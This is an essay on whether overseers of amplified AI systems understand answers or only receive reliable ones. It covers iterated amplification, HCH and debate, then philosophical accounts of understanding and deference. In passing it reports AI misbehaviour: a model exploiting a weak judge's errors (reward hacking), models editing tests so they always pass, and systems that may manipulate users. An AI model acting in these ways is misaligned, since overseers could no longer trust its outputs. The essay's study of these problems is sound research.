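# Do human overseers of amplified AI systems understand the answers, or only receive reliable ones?

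## How an amplified system answers a question its overseer could not

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions that no single person can answer or check. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Its main author is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who developed it while at OpenAI. It is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems that may be more capable than they are. The most similar proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge.

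The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, who judges, rewards or corrects a system's answers. If amplification works, the overseer gets a correct answer to a question they could not have answered themselves. They may still not understand the answer, in the sense of grasping how the reasons for it make it true. Many philosophers of knowledge treat having a correct answer and understanding it as different achievements.

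### When the overseer can no longer judge

Training a model requires a signal of how good each output was. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, it comes from the rules. When the task is to label a photograph, a person can supply it by doing the task or by rating attempts. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor understand them well enough to rate someone else's work. Waiting for results is possible but slow, since a new transit system might take ten years to show its worth. The alternative is to reward a proxy, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate the users. *Towards a Theory of Learnability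 via Debate* (2026) makes the general point that if people cannot compute the answer themselves, it is unclear how to train a model to compute it, or how to check that a trained model does.

In this invented example, which is not a guide to real prescribing, an overseer who is not a pharmacist asks what dose of a certain drug a patient with weak kidneys should get. The usual dose is 200 mg. One AI system answers 80 mg, another 50 mg, and each adds a fluent paragraph defending its answer. The overseer can compare the paragraphs but has little else to go on, so the ratings will tend to favor whichever reads better.

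Something close to this happens when a weak AI judge stands in for the person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems. The only reward came from the verdicts of a smaller, weaker model, a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers kept the correct answers out of training and used them to measure progress. The model's reward kept rising, but the share of its answers that were right peaked at about 73% and then fell. The judge stayed the same, but it told right answers from wrong ones less and less well because the model was learning to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Applying this result to human overseers is an analogy, which Kenton and colleagues themselves draw for systems slightly beyond human ability.

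### Delegation and recombination

Amplification gives the overseer an easier job than judging the whole answer. The right dose depends on how fast this patient's body removes the drug compared with a healthy body. A body that removes it at 40% of the normal rate needs 40% of the usual amount to hold the same average level. The overseer asks one copy of the assistant what share of the drug leaves through the kidneys, and it replies 80%. A second copy checks the patient's records and reports that the kidneys work at 25% of normal. The other 20% of removal goes by other routes and is unaffected. A third copy does the arithmetic, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the dose is 40% of 200 mg, or 80 mg.

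Breaking up a question in this way is called decomposition, and it produces a tree. The overseer, who holds the original question, is the root. A helper may also delegate. For example, the copy with the question about the kidneys might ask one further copy for the latest blood test and another how to read such a result in someone of the patient's age. A helper that answers without delegating is a leaf. Each helper that delegates combines the answers it receives and passes the result up, until the root combines the last few. Schemes differ in how much of the whole each helper may see.

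Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the current assistant, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. They do this a fixed number of times, k, so that H can base each new subquestion on the answers so far. H then gives a final answer A. The system stores the whole record (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Q_k, A_k, A) for later use.

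The scheme needs a person because it has no outside score for a good answer. The standard comes only from the human's choices about what to ask and how to combine the replies, and those choices mix facts with values. With the dose, someone has to weigh the danger of too much drug against the danger of too little. In Christiano and colleagues' example, which compares two designs for a public transit system, someone has to weigh construction costs against the convenience of different groups of riders. Christiano and colleagues expect the human's role to shrink, however. Once the assistant is sophisticated enough, it might even choose the useful subquestions. This matters for the dose because an overseer who is not a pharmacist may well not know to ask how much of the drug the kidneys remove.

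### Distillation and the next round

Running a tree of helpers for every question would be slow and expensive. Distillation avoids this by training one model to give directly the answers the whole tree would have given. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. AlphaGo Zero chooses each move by a long search that uses its neural network many times. Training then teaches the network to predict the move the search chose, so that the network alone plays nearly as well as the search did. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves. In amplification, a human working with many copies of the assistant takes the place of the search.

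X begins by answering at random, and the human ignores it and answers a few easy questions alone. X learns to copy those answers. With an assistant that can handle simple subquestions, the human can now answer slightly harder questions, X learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats. Beth Barnes, a researcher who had worked on debate at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in an interview that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks and the next imitates a person with a team of such models, which makes a tree of depth two. Further rounds continue until a single model does the work of a very large tree. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the amplified human both supplies answers for the model to imitate and inspects the model itself at intervals during training.

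To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, on the stored records. H′ learns to predict which subquestions the human would ask and how the human would combine the replies, then produces the training data for X in the human's place. Most of the trees of subquestions used to train the assistant may therefore involve no person.

Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition tree is "discarded as an artifact of training", and the finished model may reach its answers by a quite different route. They see this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it can also make the reasoning harder to follow. While the tree ran, a person could have read the 80% and the 25% off its branches. An overseer who asks the finished model the same question receives only "80 mg", and nothing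 guarantees that the model contains those steps in any readable form.

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five toy problems. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where a given item ends up after many applications. To find its place after 13 applications, the procedure finds its place after 6, then the place 6 applications further on, and then applies the rule once more. Amplification learned all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on the correct answers. It used about twice the computation per question but needed only tens of thousands of sample decompositions, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program played the part of the human, and the questions all had neat decompositions. The experiments show that the training loop can be stable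 but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether people can break up the questions they care about.

### HCH, the limiting case

These rounds aim at an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. Christiano offered this as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but acknowledged that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH, but *Epistemology of HCH* places it halfway between a philosophical ideal and an engineering plan, because it describes a target with enough structure for real schemes to approximate.

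Readers of the post asked how the regress ends. If Hugh answers a question by asking the machine the same question, the process never produces an answer. One commenter proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can and split up only what he cannot, so that the pieces shrink until someone can answer them. Christiano conceded that if the splitting never ends, the definition does not determine a single answer.

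So far, people have only intuitions about how much such a tree could do. A commenter proposed a bounded version in which each person has one day to think and may ask ten questions, with ten levels in all, which adds up to more than a billion person-days of work. Christiano estimated that a slightly more generous version could get from no knowledge of calculus to somewhere near general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* states the assumption that the optimistic view depends on, which is that a person above some threshold of general ability, with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants, can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

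### Debate, or one line through the tree

Debate explores the same kind of tree with less work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

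Suppose one debater says 80 mg and the other says 50 mg, arguing that kidneys working at a quarter of their normal strength call for a quarter of the dose. The first replies that the kidneys remove only 80% of this drug. If the second disputes that figure, the first points to the line in the drug's data sheet, where the judge can read the number and settle the dispute. The debaters agree about the patient's blood test, so it never comes up, and the judge follows only the disputed branch of the tree.

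Irving and colleagues give a starker example from mathematics. One debater states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many lie below half of it. If the total is false, the count for at least one of the two halves must also be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then check whether that number is prime. If both debaters play as well as possible, the judge accepts the true total without having counted the primes.

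A single line of argument can represent the whole tree only if the opponent is good enough to find the weak point, as Barnes stressed to Filan. Debate is also chiefly a training method. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the agents can simply state their answers without debating.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Developers rarely use any of this in its full form. Where an automatic check exists, such as a test suite for code or a machine-checked proof, they train against it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes such checks as one of the main drivers of recent progress, but warns that models learn to cheat in slightly faulty set-ups, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. Elsewhere, training relies substantially on labels from human experts and ratings by other models, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako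 and Goyal, 2026). A rating model extends human supervision, but it usually judges an answer as a whole, without a tree of subquestions.

Amplification still appears in the literature as a proposal, for example in the survey of earlier work in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Debate is more developed. Kenton and colleagues used it to train a large model on mathematics problems with known answers, but the evidence on how well it helps a weak judge is mixed. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how debate might one day support an argument that a system is safe, and lists research problems that would need to be solved first.

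### What reaches the root

The overseer who asked about the dose could receive only the figure, 80 mg, or the figure with the reasoning behind it. They receive only the figure after distillation, or when a single helper takes over the entire question and reports just its conclusion. The reasoning is that the kidneys remove 80% of the drug, this patient's kidneys work at 25%, and the two combine as above. An overseer who has the reasoning can redo the calculation, work out that a patient whose kidneys worked at 50% would need 120 mg, and see that the rival answer of 50 mg leaves out the 20% of the drug that the kidneys don't remove.

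Suppose the bare figure, "80 mg", comes from a system with an excellent record on questions of this kind, and the overseer knows this. The patient gets the right dose either way. What does the overseer still lack, and does that make supervision worse?

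## What it is to understand something, and how that differs from knowing it

An overseer who asks a system with an excellent record for a patient's dose, and receives only "80 mg", has a true belief about the dose and on most accounts knows what it should be. But the overseer still cannot say which facts about the patient the dose depends on, or how it would change if the patient's kidneys were stronger. Most philosophers who study knowledge would say that this overseer does not understand why the dose is 80 mg. These philosophers disagree about what understanding consists of, and about whether it is distinct from ordinary knowledge or simply more of it.

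Translators usually render the Greek *episteme*, the root of "epistemology", as "knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars of Plato and Aristotle think "understanding" is closer, because both philosophers reserved *episteme* for people who grasped causes and how truths are connected. Modern epistemology focused instead on whether a person knows a single fact, such as that they have two hands. Understanding returned as a topic in the 1990s and 2000s, largely through Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig.

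### From a true belief to an understood subject

An overseer who correctly guesses that the dose is 80 mg has a true belief but doesn't know the dose, because the guess was right by luck. Even a well-supported belief can be true by luck. Suppose someone looks at a clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. They have good reason for their belief, but most philosophers deny that they know the time. After Edmund Gettier published cases of this type in 1963, most epistemologists gave up the idea that knowledge is just justified true belief. Many now add that the belief must come from a source or method that would not easily have led the person wrong. An overseer who relies on a system with a known, excellent record seems to meet that condition.

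Knowing why something is true means knowing its cause or reason. The overseer knows why the dose is 80 mg if they know that it is 80 mg because the kidneys remove most of this drug and this patient's kidneys are weak. Philosophers write this as knowing that *p* because of *q*. A reliable source can give the overseer this knowledge in a sentence.

Understanding why something is so involves the same fact and the same reason as knowing why, but the person must also grasp how the reason makes the fact so. Grimm, in *The Value of Understanding*, insists on comparing the two on the same subject, such as knowing that a house burned down because of faulty wiring and understanding why that same house burned down. It would be odd to ask whether understanding why a feather fell to the left is better than knowing that God exists. He also gives the example of Newton's second law. A student can know from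 a reliable teacher that force equals mass times acceleration and still not see how the law works. Teachers find this out when students do well on the recall part of a test and badly on the part where they have to apply the law.

Understanding a subject, such as politics, chemistry, or how bodies get rid of drugs, is broader than understanding why one particular thing is so. It means grasping how the parts of a large body of information depend on one another. Someone can understand why one patient needs 80 mg without understanding pharmacology.

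### The boy and the burnt house

Duncan Pritchard, a British epistemologist, devised the example that philosophers most often use to separate knowing why from understanding why. In Grimm's version, from *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, a family comes home to find their house burned down, and the young son asks the fire chief what happened. The chief says that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes him. The boy now knows why the house burned down, because he can see that it did and has heard the cause from a reliable person in words he can follow. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he does not understand why it burned down.

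Grimm mentions the possible objection that a child this ignorant may not grasp the chief's sentence well enough to believe it at all. Gordon (2008), in *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, gives an adult case that avoids this problem. Gordon's friend, a sound engineer, uses an isolating transformer. He knows that 240 volts go into the box and 240 come out, and that the "safe" side is not tied to earth, but he admits that he does not understand why this is a good thing.

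Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, gives an example closer to oversight. Suppose eating meat is wrong, and someone accepts this on a trusted authority's word, along with the reason that animals suffer on modern farms. This person may have nothing to say about whether it is wrong to eat fish, or animals kept in better conditions. Similarly, an overseer who has heard that the dose is low "because the kidneys are weak" may not know what it should be when the next patient's kidneys are only half as weak.

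### What the boy is missing

Kvanvig's answer is that a person who understands has put the pieces of information together. They see which pieces explain which, and how the whole coheres. This separates the person who understands a topic from the student who has memorised a stack of facts about it. But a story can hang together and be false, as a conspiracy theory often does, so something has to tie the picture to the world. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, gives the example of a person who finds the refrigerator warm and its cord unplugged, and concludes that the missing plug explains it. In fact the refrigerator had short-circuited, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. The person thinks they understand why it stopped, and they do not. (Zagzebski holds, against this, that nobody can understand without being aware of it.)

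Philosophers disagree about how accurate a person's beliefs must be for them to understand a subject. Kvanvig requires the central beliefs to be true but allows errors in the others. Elgin thinks even this is too strict. Copernicus wrongly believed that the Earth moves in a circle around the sun, yet he surely understood the planets better than his predecessors did, and scientists explain real gases with an ideal gas that does not exist. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, answers that a scientist who uses the ideal gas law as a simplification need not believe anything false. The dose calculation also simplifies, since it assumes that weak kidneys don't affect the other ways the body removes the drug. An overseer who treats that assumption as an approximation can still understand the answer.

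"Grasping" and "seeing" are metaphors, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* criticizes Kvanvig for never spelling them out. Grimm does more to explain them. He thinks a person grasps dependence in the world, which he pictures as a map. Each point on the map stands for a quantity that can vary, and arrows run from each quantity to those it influences. For the dose, the share of the drug that leaves through the kidneys and how well the kidneys work both have arrows to how fast this body removes the drug, which in turn has an arrow to the dose. Grimm calls such maps mobile because the values can change. A person who has taken in the map can therefore anticipate how a change at one point affects the others, and which ones it leaves unchanged.

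He supports this with a comparison to arithmetic. Someone who doesn't bother to add 207 and 86 may accept a calculator's answer of 293. They then know a necessary truth without seeing that it is necessary. Telling them that the sum is necessarily 293 doesn't help, because they can take that on trust too. Grimm argues that however many statements they accept, they still need to see for themselves how the numbers are related. Likewise, the boy knows the cause of the fire in the sense that he accepts a true statement naming it, but a person who understands also sees how the fire depends on the wiring. Grimm concludes that understanding is knowledge of causes after all, but that its object is primarily the dependence rather than the statement. Pritchard objects that the comparison fails because nobody learns about causes by pure reason. He is right about where the knowledge comes from, but his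 objection weakens Grimm's description of what the person can then do less, since an overseer can look up the 80% in a data sheet and still work out for themselves how the dose depends on it.

Hills names the missing element "cognitive control" and breaks it into six abilities, all of which she takes to be necessary for understanding why. Applied to the dose, they are:

1. following someone else's explanation of why the dose is 80 mg;
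2. explaining it in one's own words;
3. getting from the reasons (80% and 25%) to the conclusion (80 mg);
4. getting from similar reasons to the corresponding conclusion, as with a patient whose kidneys work at 50%;
5. giving the right reasons when presented with the conclusion;
6. giving the right reasons for a similar conclusion, such as working out why another patient on this drug needs 120 mg.

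Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require additional ones. The fourth and sixth matter most for an overseer, because someone who has memorised the explanation of the original case could display the others.

Christoph Kelp objects to all accounts of this type. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which truths follow from which, but is completely passive and never draws an inference or makes a prediction. He says this being surely understands everything, so understanding cannot require a person to manipulate anything. Defenders of Hills or Grimm can reply that anyone who thinks abilities are essential would deny that such a being understands. The example also has little bearing on human overseers, who have to fill gaps in their knowledge by inference.

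### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

Aristotle held that to understand something is to know its cause, and most philosophers of science still hold some version of this. Hannon calls it reductionism. If the reductionists are right, then an overseer who understands an answer has more knowledge than one who merely trusts it, and there is no further ingredient to look for. Kvanvig's argument against them is the best known. It runs as follows:

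1. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, then nobody understands a thing without having the corresponding knowledge.
2. A person can understand something by luck.
3. Nobody can have the corresponding knowledge by that sort of luck.
4. So understanding is not a kind of knowledge.

The second and third premises rest on a single example. A reader learns from a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. Everything in the book is true, and the reader can answer questions about the topic correctly and explain how the facts fit together. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and the reader could as easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig thinks the reader's beliefs are too lucky to be knowledge. He also thinks the reader understands, because once the beliefs are true, understanding depends only on how well the reader sees the relations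 between them, not on where the beliefs came from. In a later, more far-fetched version, the book is wrong and the reader's dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth.

Grimm argues against the claim that a belief's origins do not matter to understanding. In one example, the CIA slips a drug into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping into the table and knocking off a vase, which by chance is exactly what is happening in front of him. Albert has the true beliefs and the right connection between them, but he hardly understands why the vase fell, since the drug could just as well have made him see a cat. In another example, Becky watches a blacksmith hit a chestnut. He usually heats the anvil so that chestnuts burst by themselves at the moment his hammer touches them, but today the anvil is cold and the blow shatters the chestnut. Becky correctly believes that the hammer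 broke it. Grimm denies that she understands, because she would have given the same explanation on the 99 days out of 100 when it was wrong.

He recognises that Kvanvig needs only one example of understanding without knowledge, so showing that luck sometimes ruins understanding is not enough. He claims that, however the details of the Comanche case are filled in, the reader's knowledge and understanding "sway together", so if luck leaves the understanding intact, it leaves the knowledge intact too.

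Kareem Khalifa, a philosopher of science, finds the example incomplete. In *Understanding, Grasping and Luck* (2013), he argues that understanding requires a reliable ability to evaluate explanations, and that examples of lucky understanding leave out how much of it the person has. He argues for the requirement in steps:

1. To understand why something is so is, in part, to have a true belief that one thing explains another.
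2. That belief must come from reliable abilities.
3. Abilities that reliably produce such beliefs must include telling good explanations from bad ones.
4. So a person who understands why something is so can tell good explanations from bad ones, reliably.

This creates a problem for Kvanvig's example of the Comanche reader. If the reader would have believed any of the other books just as readily, they cannot evaluate explanations and do not understand. If they would have noticed that the other books made no sense, their being right no longer looks like luck, and there is less reason to deny that they know. The weak point in Khalifa's argument is the third step. An ability can be good in normal conditions and still fail in a library full of plausible falsehoods, and it is not obvious that understanding requires being safe from error even there.

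Pritchard takes a middle position. He distinguishes luck that comes between a person and the fact from luck that lies only in the surroundings. Suppose the owner of the burnt house asks someone in a fire officer's uniform why it burned down. If the person is in costume and makes up a story that happens to be correct, the owner neither knows nor understands why. If the person is a real officer, but everyone else nearby is in costume and would have made something up, the owner could easily have gone wrong, so Pritchard denies that they know. But he thinks they do understand, because they asked a genuine expert and took in the right explanation. Gordon reports Pritchard's comparison with an archer who picks a target and hits it by skill, unaware that invisible force fields protect all the other targets. The shot is still an achievement, even though the archer was lucky to pick that target. If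 Pritchard is right, Kvanvig's conclusion rests on a narrower example, in which a reliable book happens to be among unreliable ones.

Hannon doubts that luck in the surroundings rules out knowledge, which would undermine the third premise. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six schoolchildren receive books and only one book gives the right capital of Austria. Asked which child knows the capital, most people would point to the one whose book said Vienna. He also cites an experiment in which Daniel Wilkenfeld and colleagues gave participants one of four versions of the blacksmith story. Becky's belief was ordinary and true, false, true by luck in her surroundings, or the product of a hallucination that matched reality. Some participants rated whether Becky knew why the chestnut exploded, and others rated whether she understood. The two sets of ratings did not differ significantly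 in any version. Surveys like this cannot settle what knowledge is, but Kvanvig's argument relies on readers sharing his reaction to an example, so evidence that most people do not share it counts against him.

Hills has a different argument, based on contrary evidence instead of luck. A student reads an accurate account of Napoleon's career, concludes that he was a great general and can explain why. Then a history teacher whom the student trusts says, purely out of dislike, that he was not, and the student ignores this. Hills says the student still understands why Napoleon was a great general but no longer knows why, having ignored what looked like good evidence. Hannon does not share her reaction. He adds that Hills herself admits it sounds odd to say that someone understands why something is so but does not know why.

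### Degrees of understanding

These examples leave the reductionists in a fairly strong position on luck. The case of the boy and the fire chief seems to count against them, because the boy has the knowledge but lacks the understanding. They reply that he lacks other knowledge, since he does not know that damaged wires get hot or that the heat can set fire to the wood around them. An adult who finds the tumble dryer dead and its plug on the floor understands at once why it stopped, without any special mental feat, because they already have the relevant background knowledge.

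Emily Sullivan and Khalifa extend the reply to abilities. Sullivan points out that ordinary knowledge requires them too. A driver knows that a traffic light is red only if they would have noticed had it been green. Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", since scientists use them every time they test an explanation against its rivals. Paulina Sliwa holds that knowing the right proposition is enough for understanding. On these views the boy understands a little and the electrician a lot, and both have knowledge. Kelp proposes a related scale that runs up to complete and perfectly connected knowledge of a topic, and counts a person as understanding the topic when they are close enough to the top to do whatever the situation demands.

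Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, has put such a scale into formal logic. Write φ for the fact to be explained, t : φ for "t explains φ", and K for "the person knows that". Knowing why is then

∃t K(t : φ),

meaning that there is some explanation that the person knows to be an explanation of φ. Wei's earlier logic of understanding why requires a second explanation, of why the first one explains anything:

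∃t₁ ∃t₂ K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ)).

In the dose example, t₁ is the fact that the kidneys remove 80% of the drug and are working at 25% of capacity, and t₂ is the rule that the dose falls in proportion to the speed of removal. In the new system, knowing why is level 1, the least that could count as understanding. Ordinary understanding is level 2, and scientific understanding is higher still. Someone who meets the standard at every finite level has ideal understanding. The logic can also express that one person understands a given fact better than another does. Vague explanations rank lower, so the explanation that lightning, arson or a campfire started a forest fire ranks strictly below each of the three specific explanations. Wei leaves open whether a stronger standard in practice means more detail, more breadth or being able to handle changed circumstances.

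Hills would deny that the steps on such a scale are just more knowledge. She argues that someone could have all the extra facts and still lack the judgment to form new true beliefs from them. Grimm's arithmetic example supports her, since accepting more statements never seems to supply the seeing. Reductionists can say that this person's knowledge is badly connected, and that to that extent they lack some knowledge. Much of the dispute is then about what counts as knowledge. Both sides can agree that an overseer may have more or less understanding, and that it shows in how they handle cases nobody has explained to them.

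### The what-if test

That agreement is enough for a working test, even without settling whether understanding is knowledge. An overseer understands why an answer is right to the extent that they can correctly say, without asking the system again, what the answer would be if one of the reasons were different, which changes would make no difference, and whether a reported reason fits the answer that came with it. The test rules out asking again because anyone can get the right dose for the next patient by asking the system. The changes must also be new to the overseer, or a good memory would be enough to pass.

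If the patient's kidneys worked at 50% instead of 25%, an overseer who knew only the answer, "80 mg", could not say how the dose would change. One who had also learned that the dose is low because the kidneys are weak could say that it would rise, but not by how much. One who knew that the kidneys remove 80% of the drug, that they work at 25%, and how these figures combine could work out that the new dose is 120 mg, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the full dose is 200 mg. This overseer could also say that the share removed by the kidneys would not affect the dose for a patient with healthy kidneys.

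A person can understand more than this. Suppose the patient's kidneys stay at 25% and the other routes of removal also drop to half their normal strength. Somebody who has only memorised "0.2 plus 0.8 times kidney function" can't use the new fact. But a person who knows that the 0.2 stands for removal by other routes will halve it, get 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and answer 60 mg.

A leaf that reports 8% where it should report 80% is a harder case. If the overseer sees "8%" next to a final answer of 80 mg, they can catch the mistake, because 8% gives 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.94, or 188 mg. More likely, though, the wrong figure passes up the tree, and the overseer receives 8%, 25% and 188 mg, which are consistent with each other. The overseer can follow the reasoning, explain it in their own words and apply it to new patients, but for kidneys working at 50% they will say 192 mg when the right dose is 120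 mg. They fail the test because one of their central beliefs is false, even though their beliefs are as coherent as Kvanvig requires.

To catch this error, the overseer needs knowledge from outside the calculation. If they know that doctors usually cut this drug sharply for patients with weak kidneys, a dose of 188 mg out of a normal 200 will look wrong. An overseer who understands only how the three numbers combine lacks that part of understanding the subject, but can at least see where to be careful. With kidney function at 25%, each percentage point in the reported share moves the dose by 1.5 mg. A leaf that reported 78% would shift the dose only to 83 mg, whereas this one has more than doubled it. So it is worth asking a different helper about the share, even if 188 mg looks unremarkable.

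## What it is to rely on an answer without grasping its reasons

An overseer who fails the what-if test may still be right to give the patient 80 mg. They are deferring, which means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, without relying on their own grasp of its reasons. Most people hold most of their beliefs about medicine, physics and car repair this way. Deference can be careful or careless, depending on what the person knows about the source and whether that knowledge covers the question.

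### Good reasons at second hand

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. So he asks whether a layperson can have good reasons for a belief when only an expert has the evidence, and answers that they can if they have good reasons to think the expert has done the inquiry the question requires.

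On Hardwig's view, this holds even if the layperson could never learn to do the inquiry, cannot judge the expert's evidence and would not understand it. He had struggled with freshman calculus and suspected that no amount of effort would let him follow the evidence for relativity. If that made his belief in relativity irrational, then people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

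He concludes that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer. The layperson may object, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether the objection is good. Asking other experts about this one, as a patient might when choosing a cardiologist, helps in choosing a source but adds another person to rely on. If equally good experts disagree, the layperson must suspend judgment or admit that their choice has no rational basis.

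Hardwig allows one exception, which is that a layperson may refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument. An overseer is in the layperson's position and has a similar reason for suspicion. Training on a judge's approval can reward answers that only look right, as happened with the weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

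Experts also defer to each other. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, on a type of short-lived particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig says that many people who co-write an article like this will not know how a given number in it was reached. William Bugg, one of the 99, told him that they were all experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to the theory that the result might require.

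Hardwig reduces this kind of teamwork to a scheme, in which the letters *m*, *n*, *o* and *p* stand for claims:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and that if *m*, then *o*.
- D knows that B knows that *n*, that C knows that *o*, and that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

This is a small decomposition tree with E at the root, and nobody in it has all the evidence for *p*. Hardwig sees two ways to avoid concluding that most science is not knowledge, and he leaves the choice to the reader. Either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding *p*, or only the group knows *p*.

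He also claims that a layperson's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows the subject, not evidence for the belief itself. On his view, the case for a claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert has established it. Almassi objects, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons is itself evidence. Almassi's description fits an overseer better. If a system has nearly always been right about doses, its answer of 80 mg makes 80 mg far more probable. Hardwig's argument still shows that the overseer's evidence depends entirely on the system having reached its answer by a sound method.

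### Reliable processes

Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. A distilled model may contain nothing that a person would recognize as evidence, so it is unclear whether his account covers it. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed from 1979, covers it more easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), whether a belief is justified depends on the process that produced it. Eyesight and good reasoning justify beliefs because they produce mostly true ones, while wishful thinking produces mostly false ones. The share of true beliefs must be well above half but need not be 100%. It can be the share among beliefs the process has actually produced, or among those it would produce across the situations that could arise. Reasoning from other beliefs justifies a conclusion only if those beliefs were justified too. So a leaf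 that never makes an arithmetical mistake doesn't justify a dose of 188 mg if a careless leaf supplied the 8%.

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to simple reliabilism concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that his belief is justified, but most people think it isn't. Reliabilists have answered in several ways, for instance by requiring that a justified belief come from a kind of process people already recognize as reliable. An overseer who relies on a system that happens to be reliable is in Norman's position unless they also have grounds for thinking it is reliable.

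### Whether the answer replaces one's own reasons

An overseer may have grounds to trust the system but also some relevant knowledge of their own. Linda Zagzebski holds that they should set that knowledge aside. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) summarizes the view from her 2012 book. If I take someone as an authority, the fact that they believe something gives me a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this preemption. I am justified in taking someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. In a second version of the test, I judge whether the belief is more likely to survive my own later reflection. Zagzebski sees no conflict with thinking for oneself, because people use their own judgment to choose the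 authority.

Her main argument comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined an investor deciding whether to sell shares. The investor knows only that a financial expert is right more often than they are. If the investor ever follows their own opinion over the expert's, they will make more mistakes than if they always follow the expert.

Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts that authorities give reasons of this kind but rejects Zagzebski's argument for that claim. He points out that the best available source may still be too unreliable to believe. Ignorant Al may know that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely than he is to be wrong on some question, but he should not believe her if she is still very likely to be wrong. The argument also overlooks that a person deciding what to believe can suspend judgment, whereas the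 investor must either sell or keep the shares.

Suppose a system answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about doses correctly, the overseer alone gets 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. An overseer who always follows the system is wrong 10% of the time. An overseer who believes an answer only when the two agree is wrong on 3% of questions, because both have to make a mistake. But this overseer leaves 34% of questions undecided, and the system was right on most of those. A doctor who must prescribe something tonight can't leave the question undecided and is closer to Raz's investor.

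The same numbers are a reason for overseers to keep their own view even when there is no third option. An overseer who discards it can be 90% confident in every answer, while one who keeps it can be about 95% confident when the system agrees with them and 79% when it does not. The overseer who keeps it still follows the system in both cases, but knows which answers to send for a second check. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, reports a general version of this argument by Katherine Dormandy. Defenders of preemption reply that the authority has probably already considered the layperson's reasons, so adding them counts them twice. This reply is strong if the overseer learned about doses from the handbook the system uses, because the overseer's mistakes are then not independent of the system's.

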